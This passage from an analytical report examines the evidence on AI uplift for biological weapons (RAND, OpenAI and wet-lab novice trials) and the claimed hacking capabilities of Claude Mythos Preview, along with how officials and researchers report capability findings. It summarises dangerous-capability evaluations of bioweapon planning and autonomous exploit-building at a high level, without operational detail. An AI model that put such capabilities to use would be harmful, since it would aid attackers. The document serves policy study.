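Three months later, President Biden signed an executive order on AI with several provisions on biology. Developers of the largest models had to give the government their safety test results, including any on whether a model made it easier for non-state groups to obtain biological weapons. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the reporting threshold was a thousand times lower. The order also commissioned studies of the risk and directed agencies to require federally funded buyers of synthetic DNA to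 use suppliers that screen orders. Nobody can trace these provisions to one hearing, and most of them gathered information, which is sensible when evidence is thin. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Critics objected that the early claims didn't compare the risk with AI to the risk without it. In an early 2024 paper on open models, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and other researchers argued that policymakers should look at marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people can already do with the internet and other existing tools.

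### Two comparisons with internet search

RAND, an American research institute, and OpenAI both published such comparisons in January 2024. RAND had teams play attackers and write plans, some using only the internet and others also using an AI model from summer 2023. Experts rated how workable the plans were and found no statistically significant difference between the two groups. If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64 percent of the time (p = 0.64). The public versions of the models refused some of the teams' requests, so the study may have understated what the models could do without safeguards.

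OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 scored higher on accuracy, by 0.88 points out of 10 among the biologists and 0.25 among the students, but neither difference was statistically significant. Gupta and colleagues, though specialists, wrongly list the study among evaluations without control groups. The participants who had only the internet were its control group.

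### What a small study can miss

Many people read "no significant difference" as "no difference". Suppose AI doubles people's success rate at a task, from 20 percent to 40 percent. A researcher gives ten people AI and another ten only a search engine, and gets a typical result, with four successes in the AI group and two in the other. The p-value is about 0.6, so the researcher reports no significant difference. But a study of this size has only about a 6 percent chance of detecting the doubling. Statisticians call this chance the study's power. With 100 people in each group, the power would be more than 80 percent.

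The researcher could have seen from the confidence interval how little the result ruled out. For four successes with AI and two without, the interval runs from about 19 percentage points worse with AI to 59 points better. A study is good evidence of little or no effect only if its interval excludes any effect large enough to matter. RAND's study had 15 teams in all, and a later laboratory pilot at Los Alamos had ten people, so neither could have excluded much.

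Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report*, published in November 2026, still makes the mistake of treating an inconclusive result as evidence of no effect. The company had novices write plans with either its new model, Beam, or a rival, Kimi K3. Reflection acknowledges that the study was small and its results were not statistically significant, yet it writes that, given the small sample and an outlier, "we can only conclude that neither model offers material bio uplift". A small sample with an outlier is weak evidence for any conclusion. Reflection also designed the trial to test whether Beam helped more than Kimi K3, so even a perfect tie would not show how much either model helps.

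### Higher test scores and stronger safeguards

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on questions about fixing problems with laboratory procedures in their own specialties. Until then, companies could cite biology benchmarks on which models did worse than experts as partial evidence that their models were not dangerous. By 2026, models outperformed experts on most of those benchmarks.

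Three companies then strengthened their protections, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections than any of its earlier models. OpenAI did the same for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 Thinking, calling this a "precautionary approach" because it lacked "definitive evidence" of the danger. Google added protections to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after the model triggered an early warning in its tests. The protections included filters meant to block harmful questions and answers.

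Anthropic also ran a study in which participants using a model without the relevant safeguards did substantially better than a group with only internet access on tasks meant to stand in for acquiring a weapon. But the companies justified the safeguards mainly on the grounds that they could not rule out a dangerous effect. A later study that found no significant effect would not prove them wrong unless it was large enough to rule one out.

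### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps people do laboratory work, rather than answer questions about it. The study randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and AI (77 people). From June to August 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together stood in for a procedure with both medical and harmful uses. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with their safety filters off. The people who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

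Only 4 people with AI (5.2 percent) and 5 without it (6.6 percent) finished all three core tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 40 percent of people with AI and 19 percent of those without it to finish. They later calculated that, with so few people finishing, the trial had a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, equivalent to a rise in the completion rate from 6.6 to about 12 percent.

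The smaller results tended to favour the AI group. On one basic skill, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the others (p = 0.059). For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more of the AI group reached the step. The researchers also pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but it does suggest that these models did not triple a novice's chances.

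Another study from the same month found a much larger effect on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports tests of 57 novices. Ten came from subjects such as English and philosophy, and 47 had a background in science or technology and some programming. With AI, they were about four times as accurate as people with only the internet. But the tests included multiple-choice questions, on which participants could pass on the model's answer, much as students in some of the ChatGPT experiments could hand in its essays. The novices also scored lower than the models did alone, so officials can learn more from the result about the models than about what people learned to do.

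In July 2026, Gupta and colleagues at Amazon and Nemesys Insights published a study of whether an unreleased model improved people's attack plans. The biology part had 139 participants with a little relevant education. Of these, 45 planned without AI and then revised with it, 45 never had it, and 49 had it from the start. To count as "material", an improvement had to be statistically significant and at least a tenth of the rating scale, for both new and revised plans. No biological measure met that standard, though a smaller benefit would have failed it too. The improvement in plans for radiological weapons did meet it, which shows that the method can detect an effect. Amazon added safeguards and retested the model before release.

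The table compares the AI group with the internet-only group in each study, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Study | Participants | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | Experts' ratings of plans | No significant difference (p = 0.64) |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biologists, 50 students | Accuracy out of 10 | 0.88 higher for biologists, 0.25 for students, neither significant |
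| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | 57 novices | Accuracy on eight sets of computer tasks | 4.16 times as accurate (2.63–6.87) |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Finishing three core laboratory tasks | 5.2% against 6.6%, or 0.79 times as likely (0.24–2.62) |
| Gupta and colleagues | 139 people with a little training | Experts' ratings of biological plans | No material uplift |

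### Clumsy hands or bad advice

Before anyone saw the laboratory results, specialists and skilled forecasters predicted that 27 percent of the AI group and 12 percent of the internet group would finish the core tasks. In an essay for METR (2026), one of the trial's authors writes that the result surprised most of them, and that several people then somewhat lowered their estimates of the current risk.

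That was reasonable, because far fewer novices succeeded than anyone expected, with or without AI. But the trial did not refute the forecasters' view of how much AI helps. They expected AI to make finishing 2.25 times as likely, which is within the trial's interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that respondents' forecasts of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the trial's results. Respondents saw one another's forecasts at the same time, which may also have contributed to the convergence. Still, this is an encouraging contrast with the Danish politicians who misread tables showing unwelcome results.

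People disagree about why the novices failed. Some say they lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill that comes from handling equipment and that a chatbot can't easily put into words. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits this explanation. Others say the models gave bad advice.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks with colleagues from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. One task they examined had a planning step that people could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as getting that step right. According to the notebooks, only 29 had used a workable plan on their last attempt. Twelve people completed the task, so the success rate for the hands-on part may have been as high as 41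 percent (12 of 29) instead of 21 percent (12 of 56).

The 29 may have been unusually careful, so the others might not have done as well with a correct plan. But Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. If bad advice was a large part of the problem, a repeat of the trial could find more uplift, and the 2025 result is already a weak guide to current models.

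### What each side cites

No one has counted citations, but in published summaries the 2024 studies remain the standard reassuring evidence. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, still cites RAND's and OpenAI's results, though it follows them with the newer ones. It names GPT-4 as the model OpenAI tested but gives no date or model for RAND's finding of "no statistically significant difference". RAND's finding was about models from summer 2023, but a reader could easily think it was current.

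People who worry about this risk repeatedly cite the finding that o3 outscored 94 percent of virologists. Bengio and colleagues use it twice in their chapter on biological risks. The result was sound, but Hong and colleagues have since shown, using some of the same models, that such scores are a poor guide to what a novice can do at a laboratory bench.

Both sides now cite the laboratory trial as well. Rodriguez and colleagues report that some people took it as proof that tacit knowledge protects us, while others thought it showed only that models from mid-2025 weren't good enough yet. The trial's own team has also stressed different parts of the results. The paper's abstract concludes that AI "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex procedures. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, which ran the trial, notes that the main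 result was not significant but then points to "a positive trend". The data support both statements, but someone who hears only one will get the wrong impression.

Amodei's two-to-three-year forecast period has also passed, ending in July 2026. The public trials do not show that AI had filled in all the missing pieces by then. But he predicted a substantial risk of this, and no trial could show that there had been no risk. The trials are also limited, since Hong and colleagues tested models from the very start of that period, and Gupta and colleagues had people write plans without carrying them out.

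### Acting before the proof arrives

Supporters of early action make their case without claiming that the studies have proved the danger. In the METR essay, the trial's co-author argues that companies should build safeguards before a trial finds an urgent need for them, because good filters take months to develop. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Companies released four new frontier models while it was running, so a company that waited for a clear result from such a trial would be acting on evidence about older models.

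Filters can also block legitimate scientists, so the essay recommends testing safeguards early to reduce false alarms and thinking ahead about which results should trigger their use. The second suggestion addresses a fair complaint about the companies' 2025 decisions. If a company adds safeguards whenever it "cannot rule out" a danger, but never says what would rule it out, no study can justify removing them.

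The essay also proposes large trials about twice a year, with quicker tests in between. This schedule only works if a company can tighten a model's safeguards after release. If people can download the model, they can remove its safeguards, and worrying results from a trial six months later would come too late for the developer to restrict it.

A harder objection is that novices may be the wrong people to study, because experts need less help to become dangerous and a trial of novices cannot show how much AI helps experts. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 on planning tasks with the model and 0.37 with only the internet. The difference was statistically significant, though even the best plans were not fully workable. In September, Anthropic described five worrying cases in which scientists used its chatbot, according to Gounder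 (2026) in *Anthropic report*.

In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that governments should not rely on inexperience to stop novices either. Their judgement is worth hearing because they and their colleagues draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, but it does not measure how often novices succeed.

### Official assessments in 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is still the broadest official assessment. Bengio and colleagues write that there is "substantial uncertainty" about how much AI raises biological risk. They think controlled studies and new benchmarks suggest that AI can help considerably more than the internet alone, but they say larger studies need to confirm this. They finished the assessment before the laboratory trial's results came out. They mention a study, then unpublished, funded by an AI industry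 group, the Frontier Model Forum, which was one of the trial's two funders. An official who relies on the February assessment will therefore miss the results of the largest study of the kind Bengio and colleagues said was needed.

British officials returned to the subject in October, when Ken McCallum, the head of the domestic intelligence agency MI5, warned that AI could change the threat from biological weapons, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026). The article also says the UK AI Security Institute found that models had become better at answering biology questions but still struggled to complete a design task from start to finish.

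Developers are also moving towards tests that resemble laboratory work. For GPT-6.2, OpenAI included an outside evaluation of how much of a simulated laboratory project the model could carry out alone (Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*). Reflection has begun laboratory trials for its more capable models. Until trials like these produce results, officials have good evidence that 2026 models have more biological knowledge than those in the 2025 trial, but much weaker evidence about what a novice could do with the 2026 models.

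## The hacking ability of Claude Mythos

Officials argued about AI and biological weapons for more than two years before the large laboratory trial reported its results. They reacted to the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview before anyone outside Anthropic had published an independent test of it. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and considered its hacking ability too dangerous for general release. That same day, the heads of the US Treasury and the Federal Reserve warned the leaders of large American banks about it. Later tests supported much of what Anthropic had claimed, but some officials claimed more than the results supported.

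### Flaws and exploits

To break into a computer, an attacker usually needs a flaw in its software and an exploit, a working way to take advantage of that flaw. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and had built many exploits without human help. The company wrote that AI models could now beat "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws.

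Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let them find and fix flaws before attackers got similar models. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It said it hoped to release similarly capable models more widely once it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous uses.

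### What Anthropic published and what it withheld

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) published the technical evidence the same day in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They described a few flaws that developers had already fixed, the oldest of which had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. They also repeated an experiment in which the model's predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, had tried to exploit flaws in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 had produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181.

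Carlini and colleagues withheld nearly everything else, because more than 99 percent of the flaws were still unfixed and publishing the details would have helped attackers. For some of these flaws they published a hash, a short code calculated from a document about the flaw. Once the document is public, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the text has not changed since April. A match proves that Anthropic had written the document by then, but not that the flaw is real or serious. Carlini and colleagues promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's developer, and acknowledged that until then some of their claims would be "difficult to verify".

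The claim about thousands of serious flaws was partly an extrapolation. Security contractors hired by Anthropic checked 198 of the model's reports and gave 89 percent of them the same severity rating as the model had. Carlini and colleagues reasoned that if the rest were similar, thousands would be serious. But Anthropic sent the contractors the bugs that already looked most severe, so the 198 may not be typical.

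Anthropic had reasons to make the model sound powerful. The announcement brought the company attention from finance ministers and central bank governors, and calling the model dangerous advertised both the model and the company's caution. Anthropic also argued in the announcement that the United States and its allies must keep a "decisive lead in AI technology", which is in its interest as an American AI company.

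However, Anthropic gave up the income from selling its best model to everyone. It lost less than it might seem, because $100 million of credits costs the company less than that to provide, and participants would pay $25 to $125 per million tokens once the credits ran out. Even so, holding back a product is an expensive way to get publicity, which suggests that the company believed its own warning, though the warning could still be wrong.

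### The first two weeks

Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) revealed on 10 April that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell had called a meeting in Washington with the heads of Citigroup, Bank of America, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo, many of whom were already in town. The article's only findings about the model come from Anthropic.

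Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on Fox News. He said Anthropic had agreed to delay a public release until officials had "figured everything out". In its announcement, Anthropic presented the restriction as its own decision and mentioned discussions with the government but no agreement.

Central banks in other countries followed within days. The Bank of Canada met the country's main banks on 10 April. On 14 April Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, said in New York that Anthropic might have discovered how to "crack the whole cyber risk world open", according to Reuters' *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026). The next day a source told reporters that ECB supervisors were gathering information on the model before questioning banks, according to Insurance Journal's *ECB to Quiz Bankers About Risks of Anthropic’s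 New AI Model* (2026).

The UK Parliament's Treasury Committee used the moment to press an older complaint, criticising the finance ministry for not committing to bring big AI and cloud companies under financial supervision before the end of 2026 (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). The case for supervising these companies rests on how much banks depend on a few suppliers, and would be much the same without Mythos.

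On 22 April, eight days after Bailey's remark, a group convened by the Bank of England said British finance was "prepared" for such models, according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). Anyone following the news would have had trouble reconciling the two statements.

These early reactions were mostly meetings and warnings, which would have wasted a few hours of some bankers' time if the claim had turned out to be inflated. Waiting two months for a thorough outside review would have been worse if the claim was right.

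### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

The AI Security Institute published the first independent results in April, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In one set of puzzles, the model had to break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview solved 73 percent of the expert-level puzzles, and no model could solve any of these before April 2025.

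The institute had also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture, and estimated that a person would need 20 hours to do it. Mythos Preview was the first model to capture the whole network, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed on a second network, modelled on industrial systems.

No one was defending either network. The testers gave the model network access at the start and did not penalize it for actions that would have set off alarms in a real company. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems", but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

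A month later, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer version of the same model. This version captured the first network in 6 of 10 attempts and the second, which no model had captured before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 captured the first network in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts each, the gap between 6 and 3 could easily be due to chance.

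The institute also calculates time horizons for hacking tasks, much as METR does for software, but at an 80 percent success rate. In November 2025 it had estimated that these horizons were doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 every 4.7 months. Both new models were well above even the faster trend. But the test set has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview passed all six every time, so the tests can no longer measure the limit of its ability.

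### What officials put in writing

From May onwards, officials set out their views in public documents that can be compared with this evidence. Frank Elderson, vice-chair of the ECB's supervisory board, gave his in an interview (ECB's *Market fragmentation is banks’ real constraint* (2026)). Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, issued a joint statement with the Bank of England and the Treasury. The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the whole EU financial system, adopted a formal warning (ESRB's *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026)). The ECB then wrote to the banks it supervises (Buch (2026), *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*), and two days later the governor of the Bank of England wrote to Parliament (Bailey (2026), *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*).

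| Date | Document | What it said about the models | Evidence it named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May | ECB interview | Mythos is a "game-changer in cybersecurity" | None |
| 15 May | UK joint statement | They already exceed what "a skilled practitioner could achieve" | No test named |
| 25 June | ESRB warning | They can carry out "fully automated cyber-attacks on complex systems" | The ESRB's own analysis |
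| 7 July | ECB letter | They find flaws and build exploits at "unprecedented speed" | The ESRB warning and guidance from security agencies |
| 9 July | Bailey's letter | Test results do not show reliable attacks on well-defended targets | The AI Security Institute's test of GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's count of flaws |

Elderson qualified his judgement with "on the basis of our current understanding". He understandably cited no tests of his own, since euro area banks had no access to the model. But he overstated the restriction when he said that only organisations in the United States had access, because the UK institute had published its results the month before.

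The ESRB's warning is harder to defend. The ESRB's supporting analysis, *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), lists a chart of model performance from the UK institute in its contents, but the warning does not mention that the institute's networks were undefended. "Small, weakly defended" systems became "complex systems", much as a failure rate on 100 leases became "AI cannot do legal work", though this error made AI look stronger. In April officials could cite urgency, but by late June the institute's caveat had been public for about two months. The ESRB's *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026) reports that it had meanwhile raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" to "severe".

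Bailey was much more careful in July than he had been in New York. He told the committee that models still struggle to work reliably and covertly in realistic conditions and are expensive to run at scale, but he warned that these limits might not last. He wrote that Anthropic "claimed" to have found 23,019 "candidate" flaws, making clear that the count was the company's own and that the flaws might not all be real.

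His letter contains a better argument for action than any of the stronger statements. If AI finds many more flaws, banks will have to install many more software fixes, and each one can cause an outage if rushed. That is a problem even if no criminal ever gets the model, and it doesn't depend on exactly how good Mythos is at attacking.

The ECB's practical advice was sensible under almost any reading of the evidence. It asked banks to submit plans by 31 October for fixing flaws faster, watching their networks more closely and checking their suppliers. To give them time, it postponed an annual questionnaire from September to February. Buch's letter describes the threat as not "tied to any single tool" and does not mention Mythos by name. Euronews' *ECB tells Europe's biggest banks to prepare for AI-powered cyber threats* (2026) nevertheless introduced the letter by referring to Mythos.

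Think tanks sometimes repeated a claim without naming its source. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, states Anthropic's claim about every major operating system and browser as fact. An official who cites CSIS would seem to have a second source but would still be relying only on Anthropic.

### The case that Anthropic exaggerated

Early sceptics objected mainly to the secrecy. A critic quoted in Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* accepted some of the results but said the announcement "smells overhyped". He wanted to know the conditions under which the model had found the flaws and how much people had helped. Carlini and colleagues had answered part of this by describing a simple set-up with almost no human involvement after the first instruction, but outsiders could not repeat the experiment.

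Others thought the model was impressive but unsurprising. The blog post *Claude Mythos #3*, by thezvi, argues that the model fits the existing trend, given its larger size and the time since earlier models. It also calls the model's hacking ability "quite scary" and Project Glasswing necessary. A model can be on trend and still be dangerous, because steady progress can cross an important threshold.

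Rob Wiblin, who had accused others of inflating the 95 percent figure, faced a similar accusation over his own video about Mythos. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, he said he was "50/50" on the question.

Anthropic replied partly by pointing to a different ability. In May, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that they had worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into exploits and combine those into complete attacks. They had been less worried about its ability to find flaws, although the thousands it found had featured heavily in April.

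### Epoch AI's review

The most thorough outside review, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), appeared on 11 June and assessed the two abilities separately. To measure exploit ability, Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and fitted a trend line to model scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Mythos Preview was clearly ahead of the trend, but the size of its lead is uncertain, and its interval overlaps with that of GPT-5.5.

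Epoch also explained why many people had thought the two models were equal. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, while Project Glasswing's members had a stronger version from April. Several benchmarks were also too easy to separate the models, with both scoring near the maximum, but newer, harder ones showed a large gap. The people who saw no difference had therefore mostly read their evidence correctly, but it came from an older version with the same name.

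Epoch had no good benchmark for finding flaws, so it had to use public records. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. This could be because Mythos Preview is much better at finding flaws, but companies may also have scanned their code more often, since Anthropic had just handed out up to $100 million in credits. A company that scans its code a hundred times as often will find more flaws with any decent model.

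Reports from individual users are mixed. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, judged the model to be as capable as elite security researchers, though the model found no new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that three weeks with frontier models had matched a year of its usual testing, but these included OpenAI's models. The start-up AISLE claimed that even small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. That result is weaker than it sounds, because recognising a flaw is easier than finding it among millions of lines of code.

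Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms when it searched curl, a widely used data-transfer program that other AI tools had already searched. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview did better than those earlier tools. Epoch takes this as a sign that older models were already very good at finding flaws. Curl may also have had few flaws left to find.

Epoch concluded that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear, and that the advantage was probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious. It cited curl's maintainers on the low number of false alarms, which is hard to reconcile with the figure of four out of five. But if false alarms are low in other projects, people would have much less checking to do. Overall, Epoch thought that the abilities were not just hype, and that their general release would force everyone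 to fix software much faster.

### Newer models and wider access

By the time the review came out, Mythos Preview was no longer Anthropic's strongest model. Claude Mythos 5, released two days earlier, completed 36.7 percent of one set of simulated attacks, compared with 29.2 percent for Mythos Preview and 16.6 percent for Claude Opus 4.8. In October Anthropic opened a three-level access programme that lets qualifying security professionals use its most capable models with fewer restrictions.

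Sceptics also pointed out that OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 and no disaster had followed. This is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but weaker evidence about Mythos Preview, which was better at building exploits and was not available to the public. Defenders had also spent those months fixing flaws, so a summer without a disaster could mean that the warning was exaggerated or that it helped defenders prevent one.

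### Two claims from late 2025

In November 2025, before the claims about Mythos, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent against about 30 organisations, with AI doing 80 to 90 percent of the work. The main evidence was in Anthropic's own records, and security specialists complained that the company had published few of the technical traces they would need to confirm the account. The idea that AI was carrying out real attacks still reached official assessments quickly. Fox notes in *5 Takes on Mythos* that the *International AI Safety Report* described largely hypothetical cyber risks in 2025 and real incidents in 2026, including partly autonomous attacks by states.

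The other claim was that groups using AI carried out about 80 percent of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. It appeared in a working paper written with a security company and hosted by MIT's Sloan business school. Researchers who had followed those groups for years said publicly that the claim was wrong, and the school took the paper down. The researchers could judge the claim from their knowledge of the groups, without access to a secret model.

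## How researchers report, date and correct capability findings

Few readers of an AI study can check it against their own knowledge, as the ransomware specialists did. They often can't tell which model the researchers tested, when, or with what settings. Researchers have proposed checklists, standard records and better ways of sending out corrections. Most of these remedies are so new that nobody knows how well they work.

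### How far studies are behind the frontier

The largest audit of the problem, *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), searched OpenAlex, an open index of research, for papers about language models published between January 2022 and April 2026. It found 112,303 candidates and kept the 18,574 that tested a named model on a practical task and reported a numerical result.

They compared models using the Epoch Capabilities Index. Few models have taken all of its benchmarks, so Epoch estimates the difficulty of each one and the ability of each model together. A high score on a hard benchmark then counts for more than the same score on an easy one. Epoch fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, and only the differences between models have any meaning. For each paper, Gringras and Salahshoor calculated:

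gap = score of the best model available at the time of the test − score of the best model in the paper

The median gap was 10.45 points among the 12,668 papers for which it could be calculated. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. The gap widened by about 4 points a year because researchers moved to better models more slowly than the frontier rose, which was about 12.5 points a year. In papers from early 2026, the best model tested was most often GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

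A test date would let readers allow for the gap, but only 18.4 percent of the papers available in full text gave one. The share was 28 percent in medicine and 5 percent in coding. Many recent models have a reasoning mode, in which they work through a problem before answering. Only 21.2 percent of the full-text papers on such models reported whether it was on. An estimated 52.5 percent of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested, and the share is rising.

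The 10.45 figure depends heavily on assumed test dates. Where a paper gave no test date, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed testing took place 180 days before publication. When they assumed a year instead, the median gap fell to 3.83 points. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a usable score, the median gap was 3.52 points. Researchers who report dates may be more careful in other ways too, so the gap in the remaining papers could be larger.

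Officials, however, read a paper after it comes out, when newer models are available. The median gap is 14.84 points if one assumes that testing took place on publication day, which in effect compares most papers with the best model their first readers could use. This is probably the most useful of these numbers for a policy adviser.

A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, extracted the information from the papers. Two people labelled a sample by hand, and Gringras and Salahshoor used those labels to correct the 52.5 percent estimate. With only one person's labels, the estimate would have been 50.2 or 58.6 percent, depending on the person. Many authors wrote only "ChatGPT", which the audit counted as GPT-3.5. Interpreting the name based on the publication date lowered the median gap to 9.01 points.

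A result isn't wrong just because the model tested is old. A hospital that uses a cheap older model needs studies of that model, and some findings would hold for newer ones too. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any experiments, so they can't say how many conclusions would change with newer models. They also found no clear evidence that papers with negative conclusions tested older models than papers with positive ones, so AI's critics don't appear to be using old models to make AI look worse.

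### Small losses that multiply

Gringras and Salahshoor also explain how modest handicaps in a test can add up. Suppose researchers leave out nine things that would help a model, such as its reasoning mode, a search tool and a better prompt. If each omission costs 5 percent of the performance that remains, and the effects are independent, the model keeps:

0.95 × 0.95 × … (nine times) = 0.95⁹ ≈ 0.63

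It would therefore show 63 percent of what it could do, although a researcher could defend each omission as minor. If each omission reduced measured performance by 10 percent, it would show only 39 percent.

For a more realistic example, they took a software-repair benchmark on which Claude Opus 4.6 scores 80.8 percent and estimated that nine downgrades would cut the score to 9.9 percent. The estimate is only an illustration, because just three of the nine steps come from direct comparisons on the benchmark, and each of those also switches to an older model. The effects are also not really independent, since extra computing time can partly make up for missing software support.

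### Two more sentences in every paper

Gringras and Salahshoor propose VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist for authors. Its three core items are the exact model version, whether reasoning was on, and whether the results are meant to describe frontier models, the systems people use in practice, or one tier of model. They estimate that reporting these would add about two sentences to most papers. For the lease study, the sentences might be: "We tested model X, version 2.1, with reasoning off. This is the developer's cheaper model, so these results do not describe the best systems available."

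They want journals to reject papers that lack this information without sending them to peer review, and they want funders to pay for access to newer models. Medical journals have guidelines for clinical trials of AI and for models that predict illness, but those guidelines don't cover the most common kind of study, in which researchers try an existing chatbot on a professional task.

The core items leave out the test date, which readers need to recognise a superseded finding. A separate specification of the checklist makes the date a condition of review but leaves out two of the three core items, and Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge they have not reconciled the versions. The two sentences would also go in the methods section, while the sweeping claims about "AI" are in the abstracts. The checklist has an item on whether the conclusions match the evidence, but a journal would not reject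 a paper for failing it.

VERSIO-AI is still a proposal. Gringras and Salahshoor plan to repeat the audit in 2028, though better reporting by then would not prove that the checklist caused it. They cite an earlier audit of 159 medical studies in leading journals, which suggests that authors report the easy details first. Of those studies, 96.9 percent reported the model version and 50.9 percent reported the test date, but only 6.3 percent reported whether the model could search the web.

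Gringras and Salahshoor also built a website, FrontierLag, where anyone can enter a paper's identifier and see how far behind the frontier the paper's model was. It requires nothing from authors, so it works for papers already published. It helps only readers who think to check, and it can't show whether a newer model would get a different result.

### Standard records for scores and audits

Checklists depend on authors filling them in, and many don't. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this problem by having software assemble the record from existing sources. A card links each score to the benchmark, the exact subset of questions, the scoring rule and the organisation that reported it. For example, a reader who sees that GPT-5 scored 99.4 percent on "MATH" can trace the number to one set of advanced problems within a version called MATH-500. The cards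 have one view for researchers and another for people in policy.

The system covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. In 96.5 percent of cases, at least one setting needed to repeat the test was missing, though some of these settings may be in documents that the software did not collect. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2 percent of model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported results for the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5 percent about half the time. Readers usually have only one score, which could therefore easily be different if someone else ran the test.

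Developers can also mark a model or benchmark on an Evaluation Card as superseded by a newer version. This addresses outdated findings more directly than anything in the other reporting schemes, but it is voluntary and the software can't do it automatically. Evaluation Cards are already in use, unlike most of the other proposals, but there is no evidence yet that they change what readers believe.

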